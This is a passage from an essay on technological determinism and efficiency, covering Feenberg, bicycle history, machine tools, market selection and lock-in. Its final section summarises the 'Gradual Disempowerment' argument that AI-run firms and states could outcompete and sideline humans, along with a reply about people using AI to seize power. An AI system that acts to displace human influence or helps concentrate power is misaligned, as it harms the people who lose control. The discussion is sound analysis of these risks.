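Feenberg's argument is stronger when he considers how designs change over time. Suppose a dangerous boiler costs $1,000 and a safe one costs $1,100 when the law takes effect, and engineers then cut the cost of safe boilers by 3 per cent a year. After four years a safe boiler costs $974, less than the dangerous one did, and the owners who predicted ruin seem to have been wrong. But if engineers had improved dangerous boilers at the same rate, those would now cost $885, and safety would still add 10 per cent to the price. Nobody can check what dangerous boilers would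 now cost, because nobody spent those four years improving them.

Feenberg expects engineers to avoid such trade-offs. In economic exchange, he says, more of one thing means less of another, but a good design can serve several demands at once. In *Critical Constructivism*, a later essay, he borrows the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term "concretization" for such designs and gives the example of the electric car, which serves both commuters and environmentalists. Similarly, a safe new boiler that costs only $950 would beat both the $1,000 and the $1,100 boilers, whether or not the buyer cares about explosions. This is Pareto dominance again, at least on price and safety.

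Feenberg thinks engineers can usually find such designs, but child labour and boilers are weak evidence for this because the new standard succeeded in both cases. Other standards caused more trouble. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) connects the Evans safety guard, a controversial device that the Treasury Department introduced under the 1852 Act, with the "failure of scientific technology" in the inspection service. Feenberg says people who can foresee a new code can often ignore the arguments against it, but it's hard to know beforehand which codes will last.

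In Feenberg's boiler case, if the law requires every boiler to pass the pressure test and the buyer wants the cheapest legal boiler of a given power, there is normally one answer, so the case does not show that efficiency is indeterminate within a code. But somebody must decide how much an explosion matters before anyone can calculate whether that code or a laxer one is more efficient.

Facts can still rule out some codes. A rule requiring boats to vent hydrogen from their boilers would have been a mistake however much people valued safety, because there was no hydrogen to vent.

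People who take a standard for granted can also overlook the harm it does. Builders who learn the normal width of a pavement may never think of the wheelchair users it excludes, just as boiler-makers stop thinking about the price of thick walls. Feenberg welcomes this forgetting when it protects steamboat passengers, but his theory of formal bias gives a reason to keep reviewing settled standards.

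### Why Soviet factories looked like Western ones

Communist factories were run in much the same way as capitalist ones, with managers giving orders from above. If values shape technology, the two should have differed. Feenberg accepts that they were similar, and that people generally make technical choices on rational grounds, using evidence and criteria of efficiency from their disciplines. Ellul would explain the similarity by saying that rational engineers everywhere arrive at the same best method.

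Feenberg's explanation is that the Soviet Union adopted Western technology and management methods instead of developing its own. Because their workers had no stake in the firm's success, Western owners had favoured machines that needed less skill and let managers set the pace. Soviet industry inherited this form of control along with the machines. The equivalent in the assembly-line example would be a cooperative buying a line designed for a firm that spends $5 on checking.

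This shows how factories could converge without there being one best method, but it doesn't rule out Ellul's explanation, because people also copy methods that really are better. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to want obedient workers, so they might have chosen similar machines even if they had designed everything themselves. A better test would be a worker-controlled industrial economy that developed its own machinery over several generations, but there is no clear example.

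Feenberg applies the same reasoning to the internet, arguing that online platforms collect so much personal data because a few large companies control them. An engineer at such a company may correctly choose the most efficient way to target advertisements, but users who controlled the platform might not want targeted advertisements at all.

### Heavy presses and high-pitched noise

Feenberg believed that prejudice has little place in engineering because it leads to avoidable inefficiency. Kirkpatrick replies with the example of the nineteenth-century printing machinery that Cynthia Cockburn studied. Unions and managers agreed to keep some of it unnecessarily heavy. Women were not allowed to work with machinery above a certain weight, so the extra weight, though it wasted effort, served the men's purpose well by reserving better-paid jobs for them.

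Cockburn also found that the men mainly wanted to protect their wages, so Feenberg could still call the bias formal. But then the difference between formal and substantive bias depends on the men's motives, even though the women lost the jobs whatever those motives were.

Kirkpatrick's second example is the "mosquito", a device that British property owners have used to drive away teenagers with a high-pitched noise that older people can't hear. He argues that Feenberg's definition counts technology as formally biased only if it increases the operational autonomy of a favoured group, whereas the mosquito mainly takes freedom away from its targets. But a shopkeeper who uses it to clear the pavement does gain some control over that space. A pavement that is too narrow for wheelchairs is a better example, because it harms the people it excludes without giving anyone else more power. Feenberg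 himself counts it as formal bias, so his definition should not require that somebody gains.

Kirkpatrick would ban some designs outright, while Feenberg generally prefers to redesign technology. Calculating how cheaply the mosquito clears a street won't settle this disagreement.

Other critics doubt Feenberg's politics. He hopes that protests and lawsuits will force experts to build neglected interests into new technical codes. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether scattered local efforts can match the power of corporations. Feenberg acknowledges the obstacles and admits that the public can be badly wrong, as the anti-vaccination movement shows. He answers that experts make mistakes too and that people forget how many safety and environmental standards began as public complaints.

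Kirkpatrick also thinks operational autonomy describes old factories better than new workplaces. Many employers now expect workers to manage themselves, and design technology on that assumption. Feenberg replied that the basic methods of workplace control have not changed since researchers studied them in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Critical Constructivism*, he adds that his argument doesn't depend on assembly lines, because it concerns a general tendency for technology to concentrate power in a managerial elite.

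That tendency is hard to test if it is compatible with both strict supervision and self-management. One possible test is to find out who can change the settings. For example, a courier may choose his own hours while an app sets his pay and assigns his deliveries. Kirkpatrick's description fits that company better if couriers can change the app's rules, and Feenberg's fits better if only head office can.

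## How successful technologies come to look the most efficient

Feenberg borrowed his bicycle example from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who distrusted the common histories of technology in which a machine succeeds because it works better than its rivals. Such histories give Ellul's thesis some of its appeal, because surviving machines do tend to look like the efficient ones.

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) applies to technology a rule from the sociology of science, that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. Physicists around 1903 believed in X-rays, which exist, and some also believed in N-rays, which don't. Under the rule, a sociologist may not explain the first belief by the evidence and the second by wishful thinking. Similarly, a historian may not explain a machine's success by saying that it worked.

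### High wheels and low wheels

The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s had a large front wheel with the pedals fixed to its axle, so each turn of the pedals moved the bicycle forward by the wheel's circumference. A wheel 1.5 metres across covered 4.7 metres per turn, and one half that size covered 2.4. A rider who wanted more speed bought the biggest wheel his legs could manage. He also sat high and far forward, where a stone in the road could pitch him over the handlebars.

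Hadland and Lessing (2014), in *Bicycle Design*, call the high-wheeled bicycle efficient and fast but difficult to ride safely. Herlihy (2004), in *Bicycle*, says it delighted privileged young men but failed as a "people's nag", or everyday transport. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" for the way different groups see different problems, and so different merits, in the same artefact. As Norcliffe summarises it in *The Rise of the Coventry Bicycle Industry*, athletic young men saw a macho machine, while women and older riders saw an unsafe one. The danger may even have been part of the attraction for a young man who wanted to show off, in which case a safer bicycle would have served him worse.

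A chain drive makes speed independent of wheel size. If the chain turns a 75-centimetre wheel twice per turn of the pedals, the bicycle again covers 4.7 metres. Hans Renold's roller chain of 1880 made such a drive smooth and reliable, and the Rover "safety" bicycle of 1885 used a chain to drive its rear wheel. Princeton's *A Brief History of Human Powered Transportation* notes that gearing gave the safety the same top speed as the high-wheeler, and that the rider's position made it more stable. But its small wheels shook the rider more on rough roads.

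In 1888 John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, patented an air-filled tyre that reduced vibration. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction of Technology*, university lecture notes on Bijker's work, few people liked it at first because it was ugly, hard to engineer and prone to slipping sideways, and sporting cyclists were not worried about vibration. Then, in May 1889, Willie Hume won all four cycling events at a Belfast sports meeting on Dunlop's tyres. Racers took up the tyre for its speed, and the rest of the market followed.

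Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer (2006) distinguish disputes about whether an artefact is useful from disputes about whether what it does is relevant. A cyclist who doubted that the tyre absorbed bumps could settle the matter by riding on one, but the same ride would give a racer who didn't mind bumps no reason to buy it. Hume's victories persuaded racers to use the tyre even though they still didn't mind vibration.

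Pinch and Bijker call the end of such disagreements closure. The air tyre is their example of closure by redefining the problem, since it won acceptance as the solution to a different problem from the one its first supporters had in mind. Closure can also be rhetorical, as when makers advertise a bicycle as safe and buyers stop worrying, whether or not it is any safer. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, writes that several designs once had an equal claim to the name "bicycle". The safety bicycle took 19 years to stabilise, and by 1898 people took it for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a diamond-shaped frame, a chain to the rear wheel and air tyres.

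Norcliffe doubts that closure ever really happened. Bicycles mean quite different things in the United States and China, and he suspects that such differences are normal. He is probably right about meanings, but the design did settle. A commuter in Beijing and a racer in Colorado can want different things from a bicycle and both buy one with a diamond frame, so people can agree on a machine without agreeing on what it is for. Cox (2018) observes in *Rethinking Bicycle Histories* that popular writers misread the theory, taking "stabilisation" to mean that nothing important happened to the bicycle afterwards.

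### Clayton's complaint

The example of the bicycle made Pinch and Bijker's approach famous. The blog post *SCOT* (2005), short for "social construction of technology", counted more than 700 works citing them. But the cycling historian Nick Clayton thought they had the history wrong.

Clayton edited *The Boneshaker*, the journal of a club for owners of old bicycles. In 1999 he opened a cycling history conference with a paper called "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum". In *Cycle History 10*, its editors Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie wrote that he had exposed "many serious historical inaccuracies", and they called his work devastatingly detailed. They were hardly neutral, since Clayton had founded the conference and they were pleased to see one of their own enter an academic debate. In 2002 he published the charge in a leading journal, *Technology and Culture*, as "SCOT: Does It Answer?"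 Pinch and Bijker defended the approach in "SCOT Answers, Other Questions", a title which suggests they thought Clayton was judging the theory by questions it was not meant to answer.

Errors about the history of bicycles passed easily from one writer to the next. *Bicycle Histories, they have a past, but do they have a future?* (2016) explains that most writers on bicycles accepted what earlier writers had said, and that consistent efforts to check those claims began only about 30 years ago.

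A wrong patent date would not affect the argument for interpretive flexibility, but an error in the story of the tyre could, because that story requires people to have valued the tyre first for comfort and later for speed. By his own later account, Dunlop began by rolling an air-tyred wheel and a solid-tyred one across his yard, and the air-tyred one went much further. If so, he had evidence from the start that the tyre would be fast. "Redefining the problem" may still describe how racers came to want the tyre, but it does not describe well what Dunlop knew.

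The same blog post lists among the main criticisms of the approach that its jargon adds nothing to good narrative history. Correcting the dates would not answer this criticism. A historian could certainly describe what women, racers and engineers each wanted without the term "interpretive flexibility". The term is still useful against someone who says that the safety was simply the better bicycle, because it leads us to ask who thought so, and when.

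### "Best for whom?"

In 1879 Harry Lawson designed a bicycle with a chain-driven rear wheel, which is now owned by London's Science Museum. The Science Museum Group's *Lawson 'Bicyclette', 1879* describes it as the "First step in the evolution of the modern safety cycle". It weighs 46 kilograms and sold badly. Nobody could have called it a first step in 1879, because nobody knew what would follow. Writers on cycling have presented machines as steps in a progression since 1869, when, according to the review of bicycle histories, they aimed partly to prove the latest model superior to all earlier ones.

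The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) argues in *Knowing Machines* that when people call a technology the best, we should always ask "Best for whom?" Women and men may want different things from the same device, and so may workers and employers.

MacKenzie's second argument applies even when everyone wants the same thing. People who use a technology learn how to use it well, and manufacturers spend money on improving what sells, so early adoption can make a technology better. He concludes that technologies "may be best because they have triumphed, rather than triumphing because they are best". (Economists have formal models of this process.)

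Suppose design A costs $100 to make and design B costs $90, and each doubling of a design's total output cuts its cost by 15 per cent. An army orders A because it happens to fit an existing vehicle, and A's total output doubles four times while B's doubles only once. A now costs about $52 and B about $77. A buyer today is right to choose A, but a historian would be wrong to infer that A was always cheaper, since its cost fell below B's only after the army adopted it.

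Expectations can have the same effect. MacKenzie's example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip. Firms that believed in it invested enough to keep up with it, and so helped to make it true. He doesn't think belief is sufficient, since many confident predictions about technology fail for physical reasons.

### What counts as a fast computer

MacKenzie also studied supercomputers, whose buyers included nuclear weapons laboratories, code breakers, weather bureaus, large companies and universities. These established institutions had no obvious conflict with one another and all wanted speed, but they meant slightly different things by it.

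In an invented example, machine X performs 200 million operations a second on long lists of numbers and 10 million a second on anything else. Machine Y performs 100 million and 20 million respectively. A weather model repeats the same sums across a regular grid, so perhaps 95 per cent of its operations are on long lists. A billion of its operations take 9.75 seconds on X and 12 on Y. A weapons laboratory may simulate neutrons one at a time, with a random event at each collision, so that only half of its operations are on long lists. A billion of those take 52.5 seconds on X and 30 on Y. X is faster only for programs with more than about 91 per cent of their operations on long lists.

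MacKenzie suggests that the history of supercomputing can be seen as a continuing negotiation over the meaning of speed. This fits a designer such as Seymour Cray, who had to decide whose programs his next machine should run well. A laboratory with one main program had less to negotiate, because it could time that program on each machine, and "fast" would have one meaning as long as the laboratory's work stayed the same.

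### Machine tools that remember

Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, include the criticism that Pinch and Bijker's account makes differences in power between groups hard to see. Such differences are much easier to see in a factory, where workers usually have to use whatever their employer buys, than among cyclists, who can buy different bicycles if they disagree. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, points out that Marx, though reputed to believe that machines make history, argued that social relations had shaped the machinery of large-scale industry.

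The historian David Noble made a similar case about machine tools in *Forces of Production* (1984). In the late 1940s American engineers had two ways to make a metal-cutting machine repeat a job automatically. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and punched them into a tape. General Electric developed record-playback but largely dropped it, and numerical control became the standard.

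Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it moved decisions from the machinist to the office. One General Electric engineer told him that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output, whereas numerical control gave that power to management. Noble also showed that the market had little to do with the early success of numerical control. The US Air Force spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading it between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories.

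But the Air Force had a good technical reason to choose numerical control. It wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces, and record-playback can copy only what somebody has first managed to cut by hand. For those parts, numerical control would have won even if machinists and owners had had the same interests. The argument from control is stronger for ordinary workshops making simpler parts, where programming was an expensive way to replace knowledge that the machinist already had. Nobody knows how good record-playback would have become for such work if it had received $62 million, as numerical control did.

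Managers did not get all the control they hoped for, either. Early programs contained mistakes, and a machine that followed one could ruin a costly part unless a skilled person was standing by to stop it. Later machines had their own computers, which let people write or edit programs on the shop floor. In the early 1980s, Arndt Sorge and his colleagues compared British and West German factories and found that the German ones more often left programming to skilled workers. The same kind of machine could be used under either arrangement, so buying one did not determine who would program it.

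### Moulding machines at McCormick

Langdon Winner described a more extreme case in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, whose Chicago works made reaping machines, spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for the foundry. The machines were new, largely untested and operated by unskilled men, and they produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. McCormick got rid of them after three years, but by then the moulders' union he had been fighting was gone.

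The machines failed on both counts if his end was good castings at a low cost, but they did what he needed if it was to get rid of the union. He would look foolish in a ledger that recorded only the castings. If he expected a foundry without a union to save him $100,000 a year (an invented figure), he could expect to recover the price of the machines in five years.

Winner relied on the labour historian Robert Ozanne, who had worked from company records. The best evidence of motive is McCormick's remark that the machines would "weed out the bad element among the men". This shows that he wanted the union gone, but he may also have hoped that the untested machines would make cheaper castings and been disappointed. Attributing a political purpose to a machine requires evidence like this, and the best-known example in Winner's essay has much less of it. Winner wrote that Robert Moses had built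 low bridges on Long Island to keep buses, and so poor and black New Yorkers, away from the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected that the law kept buses off those roads anyway, and in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) he was still arguing with other sociologists about how to interpret the story.

McCormick's case also differs from those of the bicycle and the machine tools because the moulding machines did not last. He could impose a bad process for three years, but he had no reason to keep paying for it after the union was gone. Nobody remembers those machines as the most efficient way to make castings, so political motives can explain why someone adopted a method even when the method does not look good afterwards.

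### Tests that both sides accepted

As these histories show, a technology's superiority today is weak evidence that it was superior when people chose it. They may since have improved it, neglected its rivals or changed what they wanted. A fair comparison may still have been possible at the time.

The racers who watched Willie Hume, for example, had judged bicycles by speed long before they saw an air tyre, so Dunlop's supporters did not need to persuade them to adopt a new standard. They had also shown little interest in the tyre, which makes them convincing witnesses. Other riders went on winning with air tyres, which suggests that Hume's success was not due to his strength alone, and solid tyres soon disappeared from racing. Air tyres were faster because they give way around each pebble, wasting less of the rider's effort than solid tyres, which have to lift the bicycle and rider over it.

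A historian who followed Pinch and Bijker's rule strictly could not use that fact to explain why racers changed their tyres, although it is one of the causes. The rule has the same problem with their own example of N-rays. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory of René Blondlot, who claimed to have discovered the rays, and secretly removed a prism that the experiment required. Blondlot kept reporting the same results. Wood's trick helps to explain why physicists gave up N-rays and kept X-rays, and it worked because N-rays, unlike X-rays, do not exist. MacKenzie's version of the rule is easier to accept. He asks historians to suspend judgment about whether a winner was intrinsically superior while they find out how it came to be superior, which leaves them free to discover that it was better from the start.

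Even among supercomputers, there has been a fairly clear winner. Control Data's STAR-100, released in 1974, was very fast on long lists of numbers but slow at everything else. The Cray-1, released two years later, was fast at both. Weather forecasters and weapons designers could disagree about what speed meant and still prefer the Cray, much as the owners who disagreed about the value of labour could all reject method C.

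Shermer observes in *A Two Wheeled Path* that Tour de France riders still use bicycles with the same basic design as the 1885 Rover. This looks like very strong evidence for the design, because racers care about seconds and have had more than a century to find something faster.

Racing cyclists have not been free to ride whatever they like. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure rode 45.055 kilometres in an hour on a recumbent bicycle, which the rider pedals while leaning back with his legs in front of him. This beat by about 800 metres a record that had stood since 1914. The next year cycling's international governing body defined a racing bicycle in a way that excluded recumbents. Ahmed, Qureshi and Khan (2014), in *Reviving a ghost in the history of technology*, note that upright bicycles have long been at the centre of cycling for sport and transport. Recumbents have a reputation for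 climbing badly, so they might have lost the mountain stages of the Tour de France anyway. But their absence from the race is no evidence of that, because the rules have excluded them since 1934.

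## Markets and natural selection as judges of efficiency

The recumbent bicycle lost its place in racing because a committee changed the rules. Most industries have no such committee, which gives a defender of Ellul a third way to argue that the most efficient method can be identified without first choosing ends. Firms that use worse methods lose money and close, so after a while only the better methods are left, whatever the firms' owners were trying to achieve.

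### Petrol on one road out of Chicago

The classic statement of this idea is Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He began by questioning whether firms can maximise profits at all. If one plan has a higher average return and another has a narrower spread of possible returns, neither is simply "the maximum". But a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, and it doesn't need to know why it is profitable.

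Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon every car still moving is on that road. An observer might call those drivers far-sighted, although they were only lucky. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded cars can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed route.

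The same thing can happen to workshops without anyone comparing their methods. Suppose half the workshops in a town use method A and half use method B out of habit, and a batch of 1,000 parts sells for $550. At the original prices, A costs $500 and B costs $620, so the B workshops lose $70 a batch and eventually close. If the wage is $12 and a batch sells for $300, A costs $320 and B costs $260, so the A workshops close instead.

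Method C, which both A and B dominate, could also survive. It costs $880, so if parts sell for $900 and nobody in the town has thought of A or B, a workshop using C can make $20 a batch for years. Alchian compared this to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing.

Long survival may not even show that a firm is better than its rivals. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A century-old company may also have survived by luck, and we can't judge how likely that is without knowing how many companies started.

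Firms learn by copying successful rivals and trying small changes. Alchian thought this would often leave them short of the best method, like a near-sighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of its own rock but can't reach the top of the mound because it would have to go down first.

### From surviving to maximising

Friedman (1953) went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, arguing that economists may assume that firms maximise their profits because, even if firms act from habit or by chance, those that do not maximise profits will lose resources. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which lie roughly where they would if each leaf had worked out how to get the most sunlight. The argument matters because most economic models, as Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection*, assume that firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology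 and prices.

The American economist Sidney Winter examined the argument from natural selection in 1964 and found that it depends on several conditions. Some firm has to try the best method and then keep using it. If an owner sets the right output this year by luck, he will probably set the wrong one next year, so his firm's growth doesn't spread good decisions. Profitable firms also have to expand, because even the most profitable firm doesn't drive others out of business if its owner spends all the profits on himself.

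Even when all this holds, selection can be slow. If a firm with 1 per cent of the market grows by 6 per cent a year while its rivals grow by 4 per cent, it needs about 240 years to reach half the market, and prices and machines will have changed many times by then.

Winter and Richard Nelson built a theory on these points in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, a firm's routines, such as its usual way of setting prices or replacing machines, play the role that genes play in biology. Competition tests a routine only under the conditions that firms meet. A workshop may have the right number of workers at today's wage but a foolish rule for what to do if the wage doubles. This is awkward for Friedman, because economists use his assumption mostly to predict how firms will respond to a change.

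Friedman's argument is stronger where new firms can enter easily and rivals can see and copy what works. Many workshops could learn about method A from a salesman within a month. But we can't infer from any of these conditions what the surviving methods are good for, and in some markets quick, sensible decisions lead to the worse method.

### When use makes a technology better

MacKenzie's point that early adoption can make a technology better also has a mathematical version. The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out what such improvement does to competition in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and then in a much-cited article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). The article includes a table of what the next adopter would get from each of two technologies. (They have nothing to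 do with the workshop's methods A and B.)

| Earlier adoptions | Payoff from technology A | Payoff from technology B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 70 | 17 | 25 |
| 80 | 18 | 28 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first adopter can get 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, so he takes A. This makes A slightly more attractive to the second adopter and leaves B at 4. Everyone who follows also takes A, and none of them makes a mistake, because A offers each of them more than B does when his turn comes. The hundred-and-first adopter gets 20 from A but would have got 34 from B if the first hundred had chosen it. If the payoffs rise after every ten adoptions, the first hundred adopters get a total of 1,450 from A and would have got 1,750 from B.

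In this example A wins every time, because all the adopters are alike. Arthur's main model has two kinds of buyer, who arrive in random order. Suppose half of them initially value technology A at $9 more than B, the other half value B at $5 more than A, and each sale of a technology makes it worth $2 more to every later buyer. Until one technology gets far enough ahead, each sale is equally likely to go to either. Once A is three sales ahead, its lead is worth $6, so even the buyers who initially preferred B choose A. Once B is five sales ahead, its lead is worth $10, so everyone chooses B.

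One technology reaches its winning lead after an average of 15 sales, and from then on the other never sells another unit. A gets there first in five cases out of eight. B wins in the other three, even though A is the better technology by an average of $2 per buyer if we count a dollar the same for every buyer.

A technology can also become more expensive as more people use it. For example, the best sites for dams fill up as hydroelectric power spreads. Buyers then turn to the less widely used alternative, and both technologies survive. According to Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Arthur made the view that markets choose the best technology "conditional". So he did not show that markets usually choose an inferior one.

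### Who would pay to start the better one?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), thought that Arthur's table left out an obvious character, the person who owns technology B. If he pays each of the first ten adopters slightly more than 6, and each of the next ten slightly more than 3, they will do better with B than they could by starting on A. That costs him a little over 90, and afterwards B needs no help. Since B is worth 300 more than A to the first hundred adopters, he should be able to get his money back from the later ones. (Liebowitz and Margolis put B's total at 2,090 instead of 1,750, apparently because they counted an eleventh step.)

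This is a good answer when somebody owns the technology and can foresee the payoffs. Arthur assumed that nobody owns either technology, so everyone is free to use both. His assumption fits the choice between steam and petrol engines for early cars better than it fits a patented video recorder.

Liebowitz and Margolis also separated three claims that people make when they say history has locked us in. The first is only that an early choice has lasted. Clock hands, for example, could just as well turn the other way, as they do on a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral, and nobody is worse off for the usual convention. The second is that people chose reasonably and later learned that something else would have been better. The third is that somebody knew, or could have found out, that another choice was better and could have brought it about at a worthwhile cost, but it didn't happen.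 They accepted that the first two are common, but argued that only the third is a market failure and that nobody had documented a convincing case of it.

Ellul claimed that the method people adopt is the most efficient one. A case in which people chose as well as they could but ended up with the worse technology would be enough to refute him, even if the market was not to blame.

### Keyboards, cassettes and reactors

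The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in the 1870s so that his typewriter's type bars would jam less often. In the 1930s August Dvorak designed a layout that he said was much faster. The economic historian Paul David argued in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985) that offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which in turn gave new typists a reason to learn it. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain from Dvorak's layout paid for a typist's retraining within ten days.

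Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy's report for "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They found that it measured the progress of the two groups of typists differently, which favored the Dvorak group, and that Dvorak was the Navy's expert on such studies. In a 1956 experiment for the US government, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists given more practice. That test was also small, with ten typists in each group, but later studies of hand movements put Dvorak's advantage at only a few per cent.

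The size of the advantage greatly affects how long a typist takes to recover the time spent retraining. Suppose she types for four hours a day and needs 100 hours to retrain. If she becomes 40 per cent faster, she saves about 69 minutes a day and recovers those hours in 88 working days. If she becomes 5 per cent faster, she saves about 11 minutes a day and needs 525 working days, or more than two years.

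Even a 5 per cent gain would be worth having for someone learning to type for the first time, because she has no old skill to lose. Most computers can now switch to Dvorak's layout in seconds, but hardly anyone does. This suggests the gain is small, although people may also stay with QWERTY because schools and friends still teach it. Arthur was too confident when he called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient".

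Video recorders are an even weaker example. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, gives VHS as a case in which the market locked in an inferior technology. But Liebowitz and Margolis show that Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for about two years from 1975, and lost it within months of the arrival of a VHS machine that recorded for four hours. In four tests of picture quality, *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS twice and Betamax once, and found no difference in the other. Sony had made its cassette the size of a paperback so that people could carry it around. Most buyers cared more about fitting a whole football game on one tape, so VHS was better for them, though worse for anyone who wanted a small cassette.

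Nuclear power may be the strongest of the familiar cases. In "Nuclear Power Reactors" (1990), the economist Robin Cowan asked why most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. The US Navy had picked this design for submarines because it was compact, which hardly matters in a power station on land. When the American government wanted a civilian plant quickly in the 1950s, it adapted the naval design. Manufacturers then sold early plants at a loss, European buyers got American help, and engineers learned to build light-water reactors more cheaply while the alternatives received less attention. Cowan cited specialists who thought that reactors using gas or heavy water might have been better if they had received as much.

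Ellul took the French decision of 1969 as proof that enriched uranium was the only usable formula. Cowan's history offers a different explanation, that the French may have switched to the design with which the industry had the most experience. But Britain did try an alternative. It ordered a series of gas-cooled reactors, and the first of them, Dungeness B, took from 1965 until 1983 to produce any electricity.

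Liebowitz and Margolis complain that nobody can refute claims of this kind, because nobody can know what engineers would have learned from decades of work on another design. They are right, and for the same reason, nobody can establish that the light-water reactor was the best design.

### Whose end is survival?

Suppose selection works perfectly, so every surviving workshop uses the cheapest method. This gives a clear criterion that nobody had to agree on, but which method meets it depends on prices, laws and rivals. Method A survives at the original prices, but if a tax of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour to cover the damage from smoke made B cheaper, B would survive instead. The legislators who decide whether to impose the tax therefore decide which method survives, much as Parliament decided whether mills that depended on eight-year-old workers could survive.

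A firm must survive to pursue any other end, so a defender could reply that survival is an end every firm has to share. But many owners would rather close than do certain things to stay open. A couple who run a good restaurant for 30 years and close it when they retire have not failed. They covered their costs in order to run the restaurant, just as Alchian's travellers needed petrol in order to reach their destinations.

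A firm covers its costs because people pay for what it makes, so its survival reflects its customers' ends, with more weight for those who have more money. It also reflects the ends of whoever wrote the laws the firm must obey. No single person has to choose the end, as the defender says, but a very large number of people have each chosen part of it. If they wanted other things, or if different people had the money, other methods would survive.

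One could also define the most efficient method as whichever one survives. Then the claim that competition favours efficient methods would be true by definition, and a coin-tosser who survived by luck would count as efficient. Alchian avoids this because his economist can work out beforehand which firms have lower costs. But to do that she needs prices and a system boundary, as the workshop's owner did.

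Natural selection has no customers, and the survivors may do worse by a measure they all share. Trees in a crowded forest shade their neighbours, so the ones that leave offspring are those that put a great deal of growth into their trunks. Height helps a tree only in competition with the others, so if every tree were half as high, the forest would catch about as much light with far less wood. But a single short tree among tall ones would die in the shade.

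### Armies and the freedom to refuse

Countries can be in the same position as the trees. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition limits which technologies a society can do without. A country that refuses a technology that strengthens its rivals may be conquered, become poor and dependent, or give in and copy them. Over long periods, technologies and institutions that bring power tend to spread, even if hardly anyone likes them. Dafoe thought this constraint appears mainly on a large scale, which leaves plenty of room for the choices historians find when they study one bicycle or one factory.

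Japan fits Dafoe's argument. Its rulers faced no serious foreign attack for more than two centuries and did little to improve their guns. American warships arrived in 1853, and by the 1870s Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles. The argument also suggests another reason why Soviet factories resembled Western ones. Soviet leaders feared invasion and needed steel and tanks quickly, whatever they thought about workers' control.

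This is the most convincing version of Ellul's automatism, because it explains why people adopt methods they would prefer to reject. The methods need only be best at beating rivals. For example, two countries that build missiles against each other may both end up poorer and no safer.

The constraint is also looser for some countries than for others. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has survived without one, partly because other American states have helped settle its disputes with its neighbours. Treaties and alliances, like taxes and factory laws, change which methods a country can refuse and still survive.

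### Markets that no longer need people

Markets and states often serve people fairly well, partly because firms need workers and customers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence without any machine rebelling. If AI systems do most of the work, firms and governments that rely on them will outcompete those that keep people involved. People would lose their usefulness and then their influence, and each step would look sensible to whoever took it.

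Suppose people now account for $95 of every $100 spent, so most firms survive by selling what people want. If companies run by AI later account for $90 of every $100, mostly buying chips, electricity and one another's services, they can outbid households for land and power. A bakery may then close even though people want bread as much as ever. By the test of survival, the bakery is now inefficient, although its methods are no worse than before.

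In a public comment on the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its operator intends. He worried more about a few people using AI to seize power. His reasoning is that people with loyal and very capable advisers would see the danger coming and tell the advisers to protect them.

Good advice would help, but it may not be enough. A loyal adviser could truthfully tell a factory owner that his rivals have stopped paying people to check their machines' decisions, and that he will go bankrupt unless he does the same. To avoid this, the owners would have to agree on a limit and enforce it. AI advisers might help them negotiate such a deal, so the disagreement is partly about how well people could bargain with that help.

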